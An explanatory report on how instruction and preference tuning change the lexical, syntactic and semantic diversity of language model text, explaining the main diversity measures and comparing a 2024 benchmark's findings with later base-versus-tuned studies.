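# Instruction tuning and the lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity of language model output

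## How language models are trained in stages and how variety in their text is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Several research groups have found that the later training also makes a model's writing more uniform. This can mean that its texts vary less in their words (lexical diversity), sentence structures (syntactic diversity) or meanings (semantic diversity).

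Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measured lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity on the same outputs. They found that instruction tuning raised the first but lowered the other two. This combination is less surprising once one knows what the training stages do and what each score counts.

### From base model to tuned model

In pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the words that actually come next get a higher probability. Olmo 3 is a model family whose developers publish its data and intermediate stages. The main body of text for its 7-billion-parameter version contained about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).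 Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, but it may also add more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but the training text now consists of instructions paired with good answers (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

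Preference tuning usually comes next, and two methods are common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty normally limits how far the language model moves from its SFT version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

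Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an automatic check instead of the reward model used in RLHF. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the example of a maths problem, where the model earns a reward only if its answer is correct, so the wording of the solution doesn't affect the reward.

An instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short, has gone through SFT and usually preference tuning. The amount of data differs widely between stages. Olmo 3's "Think" models, which reason step by step before answering, had about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RLVR. A difference between a base model and its tuned version could come from any of these stages or from several.

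### Variety across prompts and variety within one prompt

Diversity is a property of a set of texts, so a researcher has to choose which texts to collect. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguished two kinds of diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to many different prompts, with one answer for each, while per-input diversity is the variety among repeated answers to the same prompt.

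A model can have high across-input diversity and no per-input diversity. Suppose it has exactly one story for each of 100 prompts and returns that story word for word every time. A researcher who collects one story per prompt gets 100 different stories, but one who repeats a single prompt 16 times gets 16 copies of the same story. Conversely, a model that answered every prompt from the same small stock of stories would vary its answers to any one prompt but repeat itself across prompts.

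In symbols, let $O_i$ be the set of answers to prompt $i$, let $N$ be the number of prompts, and let $D$ be any measure that gives a set of texts a diversity score. Then

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D(\{\text{one answer from each } O_i\}).$$

Kirk and colleagues measured both per-input and across-input diversity, using 500 prompts and 16 answers to each. Guo and colleagues measured only across-input diversity, on 10,000 inputs per task, because they wanted to study general habits of language. Karouzos and colleagues base their main figures on per-input diversity, using 16 answers to each prompt. These are separate measures, so a result for one does not contradict a result for the other.

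### The benchmark's three measures

For lexical diversity, Guo and colleagues used Unique-*n*. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so that "the dog" is a 2-gram. The score is

$$\text{Unique-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}.$$

They pooled a model's outputs, drew 40,000 *n*-grams at random for each *n*, and averaged the scores for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. Because the outputs are pooled, a word that appears in two different stories counts as a repetition.

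A set containing "the dog ran home" twice has eight words, four of them different, so Unique-1 is 4/8. It also has six 2-grams, three of them different, and four 3-grams, two of them different, so the average of the three ratios is 0.5. Replacing the second sentence with "a hound sprinted back" makes all eight words different, which raises Unique-1 to 8/8 and the average to 1, although the meaning hardly changes.

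Measuring syntactic diversity takes more steps. A parser, itself a trained program, turns each sentence into a dependency tree, in which every word is a node linked to the word it depends on. In "the dog ran home", "the" depends on "dog", while "dog" and "home" both depend on "ran". Each word is then replaced by its part of speech (determiner, noun, verb, adverb).

Guo and colleagues compared trees using the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel, which Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues introduced in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (2011). A kernel is a function that returns a similarity score for two objects. This one relabels the trees in rounds, each time combining every node's label with those of its neighbours. For example, "noun" becomes "noun attached to a determiner and a verb", and the next round adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. In the simplest version of the kernel,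 the similarity of two trees is the number of matches between their labels, counting both the original labels and the new ones.

Before any relabelling, the trees for "the dog ran home" and "the dog ran" match on three labels: determiner, noun and verb. After one round of relabelling, the determiner and noun still match, but the verb does not, because it has an adverb attached only in the first sentence. The total is 5, whereas "the dog ran home" scores 8 against itself. It also scores 8 against "A hound sprinted back" if the parser tags "home" and "back" alike, so the syntactic distance between these two sentences is zero.

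Syntactic diversity is the mean distance over all pairs of sentences:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{syn}}(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} WL(s_i, s_j),$$

where $\binom{n}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $n$ sentences. The formula writes the distance simply as $WL$, without the conversion from similarity to distance. One feature of the method is easy to miss. The trees record which word attaches to which, and not the order of the words, so a change in word order alone would leave the score where it was.

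Semantic diversity has the same form with a different distance. Sentence-BERT, a neural network, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus that value and so runs from 0 to 2, and Guo and colleagues halved it to fit the range 0 to 1:

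$$\text{Div}_{\text{sem}}(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \frac{1-\cos(e(s_i), e(s_j))}{2},$$

where $e(s)$ is the embedding of sentence $s$. If the dog and the hound had a cosine of 0.8 (an invented but plausible figure), their semantic diversity would be 0.1. Their lexical diversity is 1 and their syntactic diversity 0. A model can therefore gain in vocabulary while it loses in structure and meaning, and nothing in the arithmetic is strained.

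The halving matters when comparing scores across papers. Both Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues also averaged cosine distances between Sentence-BERT embeddings, but did not halve them, so a score of 0.20 in their work corresponds to 0.10 on the benchmark's scale. They also embedded whole answers, whereas the benchmark compares sentences. Kirk and colleagues describe a count of distinct *n*-grams as a measure of syntactic diversity, but this report calls it lexical.

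### Other measures in the literature

Unique-*n*, which many authors call distinct-*n*, falls as texts get longer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct *n*-grams (EAD). Instead of dividing the number of different tokens $N$ by the total $C$, they divide by the number of different tokens one would expect if someone drew $C$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of size $V$, each equally likely:

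$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

The correction is negligible for eight words, but for 40,000 words and a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu and colleagues used in their simulations, it reduces the divisor from 40,000 to about 22,300. In a test on ten dialogue systems, EAD correlated with human ratings of diversity slightly better than the plain ratio did (0.70 against 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 against 0.56 on the other). Real text uses some words far more often than others, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD still declined with length on Twitter posts.

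The Vendi Score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many really different items a set contains. The researcher picks a similarity function, fills a table $K$ with the similarity of every item to every other, and computes

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, numbers that show how the similarity table splits into independent directions. The score is 1 if all $n$ items are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4, so they count as rather less than one and a half texts. An average of pairwise distances is harder to read in this way. If a large sample falls into two equal groups with nothing in common, the average is about 0.5; with four groups it is 0.75 and with eight 0.875,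 while the Vendi Score doubles each time. The score measures whatever the similarity function measures. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, computed it once from *n*-gram counts, as a lexical measure, and once from embeddings, as a semantic one.

Precision and recall compare a model's texts with human texts. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) adapted the method from image generation in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They took 4,000 texts from a model and 4,000 by people and turned each into an embedding, a point in space. They drew a ball around each human point, reaching to its fourth-nearest human neighbour, and treated the area covered by these balls as the region of human writing. They defined the model's region in the same way. They used precision, the share of model texts that fall in the human region,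 to measure quality, and recall, the share of human texts that fall in the model's region, to measure diversity. A model that wrote only competent football reports would have high precision and low recall. A narrow collection of human texts is easier to cover, so it can make a model's recall misleadingly high.

Two of the later comparisons also use a measure of logical diversity. A classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI) labels each pair of texts by whether one follows from the other (entailment) or contradicts it. Contradictions raise the diversity score, and entailments lower it.

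Researchers have not settled how closely such scores match human judgements of variety. Kirk and colleagues cite an evaluation by Tevet and Berant as evidence that their measures agree well with human judgement, but Guo and colleagues cite the same evaluation as evidence of a notable disparity between such measures and human judgement.

### Length, quality and temperature

The oldest problem with these measures is text length. Psychologists who studied children's speech noticed decades ago that a child who talks more scores lower on the plain ratio of different words to total words, because each additional word adds to the total but only sometimes to the number of different words. Liu and colleagues reproduced the effect with texts drawn from one fixed distribution of words, where the score fell sharply as length increased. This matters because tuning can change how long a model's answers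 are. The benchmark's fixed sample of 40,000 *n*-grams removes the most obvious part of the bias. Length can also affect the other measures, since a longer sentence has a larger syntactic tree with more places to differ, and a longer answer has room for more topics. Karouzos and colleagues included summarisation among their tasks partly because summaries have a bounded length.

Poor text can raise or lower diversity scores. An untrained model that emits random tokens has very high lexical diversity, as Guo and colleagues point out, and irrelevant or noisy content can also raise semantic diversity. Le Bronnec and colleagues note that random words get a perfect score on Self-BLEU, another common measure based on word overlap. Repetition, by contrast, lowers scores. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that base models asked for a story often produced degenerate, repetitive text or something that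 was not a story, so they supplied the first 20 tokens of a human story to guide the models. A base model stuck in a loop will score low on Unique-*n* however large its vocabulary, and a tuned model may then look lexically richer only because it does not loop. Of the measures described here, only precision helps detect bad text, which is why Friedman and Dieng advise using theirs alongside a measure of quality.

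Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Before sampling, the program divides each candidate token's raw score by the temperature, so lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have roughly 0.91 and 0.09 at temperature 0.6. In the benchmark's story task, higher temperatures raised lexical diversity but had no consistent effect on semantic diversity, and the ranking of most models stayed the same.

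Researchers have not agreed on a standard sampling temperature. Guo and colleagues used 0.6, as did Karouzos and colleagues, while Kirk and colleagues and Peeperkorn and colleagues used 1. A comparison can still be uneven when every model runs at the same temperature. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1, but Karouzos and colleagues ran it at 0.6 to match the tuned models, which probably made its output somewhat less varied than in ordinary use.

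## What Guo, Shang and Clavel measured and found

Guo and colleagues compared six families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Mistral NeMo from Mistral, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google, Falcon from the Emirati institute TII and OLMo from the American institute Ai2. From each family they took the version closest to 7 billion parameters, so the models ranged from 7 to 12 billion. The developers released them between May 2023 and September 2024 and trained them on anywhere from 1.5 trillion tokens of text for Falcon to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

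The models' tuning also differed. Guo and colleagues list SFT and DPO for Llama, Qwen and OLMo, and SFT and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF, for Gemma. They list only SFT for Mistral NeMo and Falcon, so two of the six tuned models may have had no preference tuning.

Each model did five tasks, which the researchers ordered from least to most creative:

- continue a passage from Wikipedia
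- translate French news into English
- summarise a BBC article
- write the last line of a dialogue
- continue a story from a prompt that someone had posted on Reddit

Guo, Shang and Clavel generated one output for each of 10,000 inputs per task, so all their results concern diversity across inputs. They used base models for the Wikipedia task and tuned models for the other four. They kept the instructions short (for stories, "Please continue the following story") so that the prompt would not shape the style. They set the temperature to 0.6 and report a "top-k" of 0.9, which is presumably a nucleus threshold, since k is normally a whole number. Such a threshold limits the model to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which excludes very rare words.

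### Tuned models against their base versions

Guo and colleagues ran the base and tuned versions of all six model families on the story task. The tuned versions had higher lexical diversity than the base versions, but lower syntactic diversity and slightly lower semantic diversity.

The tuned models gained lexical diversity in the benchmark, though people often summarise it as finding a loss of lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) correctly report a lexical gain and a semantic loss, and add that the comparison was across different inputs.

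The split is consistent with the correlations across the whole benchmark. Lexical scores were almost uncorrelated with syntactic scores (0.13) and semantic scores (−0.14), while syntactic and semantic scores were moderately correlated with each other (0.55).

It is hard to tell how large the changes are, because Guo and colleagues show this comparison only in a figure, with no table of the base models' scores and no significance test. With 10,000 stories per model, chance is unlikely to produce a big difference, but the semantic change is small, so a test would have been useful there. They also warn that these conclusions apply to story generation and may not hold for other kinds of writing. For instance, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* that newer tuned models had less lexical diversity in news writing than older base models.

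Some of the lexical gain could also reflect repetition in the base models' stories. Guo and colleagues checked by hand that the models wrote coherent text in all five tasks, but in those tasks the base models only continued Wikipedia passages. They report neither a coherence check nor a quality score for the base models' stories.

The researchers compared the stages of tuning in OLMo, whose developers had published the intermediate versions. OLMo was trained first with SFT on Tulu v2, a collection of instructions with answers, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers judged by an AI model. SFT had little effect on any of the three measures. DPO lowered syntactic diversity and raised lexical diversity. The researchers don't mention a change in semantic diversity from DPO, so the evidence for a semantic loss comes from the comparison of all six families.

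During OLMo's pretraining, lexical diversity fell sharply from the very high level of an untrained model by the first checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, then rose slowly for the rest of pretraining without levelling off. Syntactic diversity also fell early but soon settled into a narrow range, while semantic diversity rose from the start and then flattened. DPO thus continued the rise in lexical diversity but lowered syntactic diversity, which had long been stable.

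Guo and colleagues conclude that additional training at any stage enriches vocabulary, while training towards human preferences narrows grammar and meaning. Their results only partly support this. SFT did not noticeably enrich OLMo's vocabulary, even though it is additional training. And if Falcon and Mistral NeMo had only SFT, preference tuning cannot explain any syntactic diversity they lost. Guo and colleagues also suggest that the OLMo result may reflect the particular SFT and DPO datasets. This caution seems sensible, since Karouzos and colleagues later found in Olmo 3 that the same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data.

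### Stories by people and by models

The table lists the tuned models' story scores next to scores for stories that Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. All figures here are multiplied by 100. The last column comes from a separate test of sentence structure.

| Writer | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Syntactic recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.04 | 65.35 | 44.90 | – |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 56.90 | 58.12 | 43.01 | 65.87 |
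| Gemma 2 9B | 56.24 | 57.58 | 41.90 | 37.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.95 | 55.47 | 43.19 | 75.27 |
| Falcon 7B | 52.94 | 52.58 | 43.91 | 75.00 |
| OLMo 7B | 52.46 | 53.76 | 42.71 | 39.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.28 | 55.62 | 42.32 | 35.20 |

Every model scored below people on all three kinds of diversity. The gap was 7 to 13 points for syntax, 2 to 7 for vocabulary and 1 to 3 for meaning, but a point does not mean the same thing on each scale. Three points is a fairly large gap in semantic diversity because those scores vary little. Two sentences from unrelated stories usually have embeddings with a cosine near zero, which gives a score of about 50, and human writing varied only from 42.49 to 47.33 across the five tasks.

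On this task, the tuned models scored below people on lexical diversity even though tuning had raised their scores. Where tuning raised a score, the base model must have been further behind, so tuning cannot have caused the lexical gap and if anything narrowed it. Without the base models' scores for sentence structure, one cannot tell how much of that gap existed before tuning.

Guo and colleagues write that Qwen2.5 shows significantly higher diversity in stories than Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo on every aspect, and they connect this with its developers' lighter filtering of the training data. In their table, however, Qwen2.5 beats all three only on semantic diversity. It is slightly below Gemma 2 on lexical diversity (55.95 against 56.24), and below both Gemma 2 (57.58) and Llama 3.1 (55.62) on syntactic diversity. The published table has the same numbers as the preprint's, so the mismatch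 does not come from an error that the journal later corrected.

They also write that models with less pretraining, such as Falcon and OLMo, consistently have lower lexical diversity. However, these two models have the lowest lexical diversity scores in only one of the five tasks, translation. On stories, Llama 3.1 scored below both, although it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. OLMo's checkpoints are better evidence that more pretraining increases lexical diversity, because they are the same model after different amounts of training.

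### Which sentence structures the models miss

Guo and colleagues applied the precision and recall method of Le Bronnec and colleagues to the stories because an average distance between sentences does not show which human sentence structures a model fails to use. They replaced the method's text embeddings with distances between dependency trees, so both scores compare sentences by structure.

Precision was above 99% for every model, so almost all the sentences the models wrote had structures similar to those in the human stories. Recall ranged from 35.20% for Llama 3.1 to 75.27% for Qwen2.5. About two thirds of the human sentences had structures outside the range of Llama 3.1's output.

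The researchers illustrate the differences with sequences of parts of speech. People used the patterns in phrases such as "right along with", "the cackling of the fire" and "the old woman down the street", which were missing from the models' trees. The models overused the patterns in phrases such as "her voice soft" and "its feathers stained with blood", which attach a noun and a short description to the main sentence without a full verb.

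Recall and mean distance rank the models differently. Falcon has the lowest mean distance of the six but the second-highest recall, at 75.00%. Gemma 2 is second on mean distance and second from last on recall. Guo and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, but it can easily arise. If a model writes 95 sentences of nearly the same shape and 5 very unusual ones, about nine in ten pairs consist of two similar sentences, so the mean distance is low. Recall can still be high because the unusual sentences have no close neighbours. The method therefore draws a large ball around each of them, which may take in many human sentences. Whether this happened with Falcon is unknown.

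This matters for the result on tuning, which is based only on mean distance. The researchers do not report recall for base models. Tuning may make typical sentences more alike without shrinking the full range of structures much, or it may also shrink that range.

Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the missing structures. They cite earlier findings that models memorise sentence templates during pretraining and that later tuning rarely overwrites them. More than 80% of OLMo's training text came from web pages and less than 0.3% from Project Gutenberg books, one of the few sources that resemble fiction. A model trained on so little fiction might lack some of fiction's sentence patterns even before tuning. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but it would mean that tuning accounts for only part of the difference between model and human writing.

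### Dialogue and the less creative tasks

Model output can be more diverse than human text. In the dialogue task, all six models scored above the human reference on lexical diversity (40.68 to 50.53, against 40.25), though Falcon only barely, and on semantic diversity (45.25 to 46.69, against 44.38). All six scored below the human reference of 72.03 on syntactic diversity.

Guo and colleagues explain this by the dataset, DailyDialog, whose conversations are scripts for people learning English. Their topics are everyday and their vocabulary is limited, whereas the models' output often moved the conversation towards something more complex. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If simple topics were the whole reason, the earlier lines of the same dialogues, which served as the input, should score low as well, but their lexical score is 50.27, about as high as that of the best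 models. The last lines may also score low because they are unusually formulaic, since so many conversations end with thanks and a goodbye.

In summarisation, too, all the models had higher lexical diversity than the human summaries but lower semantic diversity. Their syntactic diversity scores ranged from 33.88 for Llama 3.1 to 56.87 for Falcon, while the human summaries scored 46.27. Only Falcon and OLMo, the oldest models in the benchmark, exceeded the human syntactic score, and the same two were the only models to exceed it in translation. Their lead may not be a strength, because higher syntactic diversity often went with lower scores on the automatic quality measures. However, the researchers suggest that these measures may not reward varied sentences.

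The Wikipedia task is the only one in the table that used base models. Their lexical diversity scores ranged from 55.52 to 63.12, compared with 67.08 for the real continuations, while four of the six models exceeded the human syntactic score. These differences are in the same direction as on stories, and the base models' vocabulary was less diverse than people's before any tuning.

### Other influences on the scores

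In the remaining experiments, again on stories, a higher temperature increased lexical diversity and only slightly reduced relevance to the prompt. Syntactic diversity fluctuated without a clear trend for most models, but for OLMo and Falcon it fell as the temperature rose, even though more random sampling might be expected to increase it.

Guo and colleagues also tried adding "and be as creative as possible" to the instruction and found little change on all three measures. They infer that simple changes to the prompt are unlikely to make a model's writing more diverse. One added phrase is weak evidence for this, since a prompt could also name a style, a narrator or a setting.

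To study the effect of size, they ran versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Lexical diversity rose steadily with size, while syntactic diversity rose up to 7 billion parameters and then declined. They also tried quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduced both lexical and syntactic diversity. The lexical loss was greater in the small models, and the syntactic loss was clearer in the large ones.

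Semantic diversity did not change consistently with temperature, the creative prompt, model size or quantization. In these experiments, only early pretraining and instruction tuning shifted it in a consistent direction.

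## Whether other comparisons of base and tuned models agree

Later studies agree with the benchmark that tuning reduces semantic diversity. Their evidence that it also reduces syntactic diversity is weaker. Their results on lexical diversity conflict with the benchmark's and with each other.

### Semantic diversity

The closest follow-up is by Peeperkorn and colleagues, who used the same collection of Reddit prompts and stories but measured variety within each prompt. They chose prompts that at least 50 people had answered and removed offensive ones, which left 53 prompts with 50 human stories each. They tested five model families at 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, OLMo and OLMo 2. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1, with a limit of 500 tokens per story. Each story started from the opening words of a different human story.

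Tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat format and base models do not, so the format could cause a difference in diversity. Peeperkorn and colleagues therefore ran the tuned models twice, once with the base models' completion prompt and once with a chat prompt. With either prompt, the tuned models had lower semantic diversity than the base models in all five families (p < .001), both on the Vendi Score and on truncated entropy, which reflects how widely the embeddings spread. The chat format lowered diversity further, but it can't be the whole cause because the drop also appears when tuned and base models receive the same prompt.

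The human openings probably make the loss of diversity look smaller than it is, because even a model that would otherwise keep writing the same story has to continue 50 different beginnings.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also computed recall over the stories from all 53 prompts together. Recall fell clearly after tuning, while precision rose. This pooled measure is closer to the benchmark's comparison across inputs, though the pool still contains 50 stories for each prompt. Karouzos and colleagues found lower semantic diversity in both fully tuned versions of Olmo 3 on all 15 of their tasks, so the loss is not limited to stories.

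Peeperkorn and colleagues tested OLMo and OLMo 2 after each stage of tuning. SFT lowered diversity, DPO lowered it further and RLVR had little effect. DPO caused much larger drops than SFT in recall and in MAUVE, a score for how closely a model's texts as a whole resemble human ones.

They then tried to recover some of the lost variety without retraining. Their method, conformative decoding, runs the tuned model and its base version side by side. At each step the program keeps only the tuned model's likeliest tokens (a nucleus threshold of 0.95) and gives each remaining token $x$ the score

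$$\gamma \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

It turns the scores back into probabilities and draws a token. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value they used, the two models count equally. Suppose the tuned model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.5 each. The mixture gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely word appears more than twice as often as it does with the tuned model alone.

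Diversity within prompts rose significantly in four of the five families, without a loss of precision. Llama 3.1 was the exception. Tuning had reduced its diversity the least, and the new method reduced its lexical diversity slightly further. The gains were modest, partly because the tuned model still determines which words are available. Mixing the probabilities before discarding unlikely words increased diversity more but often produced poor text.

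### Syntactic diversity

Two later studies looked at sentence structure, but neither repeated the benchmark's test.

Gude and colleagues gave models a headline from the New York Times and the first three words of the article, and had them write the opening paragraph. They parsed the results with the English Resource Grammar, a grammar that linguists wrote by hand and that assigns each phrase to a detailed type of construction. Then they computed the Shannon index,

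$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$ among all constructions. Four equally common constructions give an index of 1.39. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the index drops to 0.17.

Human journalists had the highest syntactic diversity, followed by older base models and then newer tuned models. The newer models heavily used phrases such as "killing all on board", which resemble a pattern that tuned models overused in the benchmark's stories.

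The researchers suggest that instruction tuning narrows a model's expressive range, but their comparison can't establish this. They compared older models (the first LLaMA models, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B) with newer ones (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral 7B and GPT-4o). The two groups differ in training data, size and developer as well as in tuning, and no model appears in both a base and a tuned version.

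The prompts also differed. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, which alone could remove some variety. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 35 to 39% of the older models' output but only 1 to 4% of the newer models', and sentence fragments fell from at least 10% to 2%. About a third of the sentences in the human paragraphs were that short. A change in the news itself probably doesn't explain the difference in diversity, because the human paragraphs from 2023 and 2025 were almost equally diverse.

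*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) did compare base and tuned versions of the same models, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models replaced one speaker in 707 conversations from DailyDialog, the benchmark's dialogue dataset. A parser broke every turn into grammar rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Eberstadt then counted how many of the rules in a human turn reappeared in the model's reply.

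The tuned version reused more rules in all eight pairs, with rates of 19 to 26% for tuned models and 14 to 17% for base models. However, the tuned replies also shared more rules with human turns from unrelated conversations, so imitation of the other speaker can't explain the whole difference.

The replies of the tuned models also contained more different rules each, which gave them more chances of a match. The matches are therefore weak evidence that tuned models rely on a small stock of common constructions, which any English text is likely to share. When Eberstadt held the number of rules constant, the result reversed, and the tuned models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a rule from the preceding turn. Eberstadt ran this check only on real preceding turns, not on unrelated ones. Overlap with a human turn also differs from diversity, because a model could share many rules with people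 and still vary its sentences a great deal.

The evidence for the benchmark's syntactic result still comes mainly from its own six model families. Gude and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it has several possible causes. Eberstadt's result is compatible with either a loss or a gain in syntactic diversity.

### Lexical diversity

The studies disagree about lexical diversity. Guo and colleagues found that tuning raised it in stories, but Peeperkorn and colleagues, using prompts from the same dataset, found that tuning lowered it in all five model families (p < .001).

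Gude and colleagues also report a lexical loss, larger than the syntactic one, but they measured it by counting "lexical types", which are fine-grained grammatical classes of words, rather than vocabulary. "Undermines", for instance, belongs to the class of verbs that take a noun phrase as their object. A text with a hundred different verbs of this class and a text that repeats one of them would both count as using a single type.

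The types that distinguished the older models were mostly pronouns such as "I", "you" and "we", which are common in quoted speech. The newer models leaned towards ordinary nouns, adjectives and transitive verbs. Punctuation marks also count as types, and the newer models used a much narrower range of them. The result may therefore reflect how often a model quotes people more than how many different words it uses.

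*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) shows more clearly how lexical results can diverge. The study compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, each model wrote five rationales, or short explanations of its answer, at temperature 0.7. The researchers scored each set of five with Unique-2, calculated over all five rationales together, and with one minus Self-BLEU, which is high when each rationale shares few word sequences with the other four.

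The three models and three question sets gave nine comparisons. Unique-2 fell in six and rose in three, although one of the rises was not significant. Variety between rationales fell significantly in all nine. The largest drop was from 0.813 to 0.626, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

An invented example shows how the two scores can move in opposite directions. One model writes "no no no no" and "yes yes yes yes". The texts share no words, so variety between them is at its maximum, but only two of their six two-word sequences are distinct, giving a Unique-2 of 0.33. Another model writes "the old dog slept" and "the old dog barked". These texts are nearly identical, yet four of their six sequences are distinct, giving a Unique-2 of 0.67. The scores differ because repetition within a text lowers Unique-2 but doesn't affect variety between texts, while repetition between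 texts lowers both.

### Why the lexical results conflict

The table sorts the results by this difference in the measures.

| Study | Measure | Does repetition within a text lower the score? | Temperature | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Unique-*n*, one story per prompt | Yes | 0.6 | Rise |
| Karouzos and colleagues, stories only | EAD, 16 stories per prompt | Yes | 0.6 | Rise |
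| Proskurina and colleagues | Unique-2, five rationales per question | Yes | 0.7 | Rise or fall |
| Proskurina and colleagues | One minus Self-BLEU, five rationales per question | No | 0.7 | Fall |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Vendi Score on *n*-grams, 50 stories per prompt | No | 1 | Fall |

Tuned models scored lower than base models on every diversity measure that only compares texts with each other. On measures that also count repetition within a text, they scored higher in some comparisons and lower in others. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of measure, because tuned models repeat themselves less within a text but give more similar answers to the same prompt.

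The difference between comparing stories across prompts and within them does not fully explain why the results disagree. The benchmark took one story per prompt and Peeperkorn and colleagues took 50, and a tuned model could well have a wide vocabulary across prompts while reusing the same words within each. But Karouzos and colleagues also worked within prompts, on stories from the same Reddit collection, and their lexical score rose steeply, from an EAD of 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model.

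The task also matters. Guo and colleagues found that preference tuning increased lexical diversity, whereas Kirk and colleagues had found a loss, and Guo and colleagues suggested that the studies differed because their tasks did, as the likely reason. The Olmo 3 results partly support this. Karouzos and colleagues' full results include clear falls in EAD, although they write that it stays stable or increases. In the Think model, for example, it fell from 0.67 to 0.59 on one-sentence news summaries (XSum) and from 0.45 to 0.32 on school maths problems (GSM8K). But the task can't explain why two studies of Reddit stories disagree.

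In the study of rationales, the tuned models wrote longer explanations on every question set, and greater length tends to lower Unique-2. Proskurina and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. They used only questions on which the base and tuned versions chose the same answer, and cut each pair of rationales to the length of the shorter one. Llama's gain in Unique-2 grew from 0.022 to 0.053 and Mistral's from 0.031 to 0.050, while Qwen's loss of 0.034 almost disappeared. Variety between rationales still fell in all three. Greater length had apparently lowered the tuned models' Unique-2 scores in the original comparison, although the restriction to shared answers may also have contributed to the change.

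The effect of temperature is harder to assess, because none of the studies in the table ran both base and tuned models at several temperatures. The benchmark compared them only at 0.6. If a higher temperature increases lexical diversity more in base models than in tuned ones, the lexical gain from tuning might shrink or reverse at the temperature of 1 that Peeperkorn and colleagues used.

### Whether base models repeat themselves at low temperature

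Base models may score low on Unique-*n* and EAD because they get stuck in loops, and a low temperature such as 0.6 could make looping more likely. This hypothesis would explain several of these findings.

The story results for Olmo 3 fit this hypothesis. From the base model to the tuned one, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the embeddings of the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues read this as varied wording for much the same content. Their reading fits the tuned model but doesn't explain why the base model's stories had such low lexical diversity and yet differed so much in meaning. Loops would explain both, because 16 stories that each repeat a different phrase would have low lexical diversity but still be far apart in meaning, like the "no" and "yes" texts.

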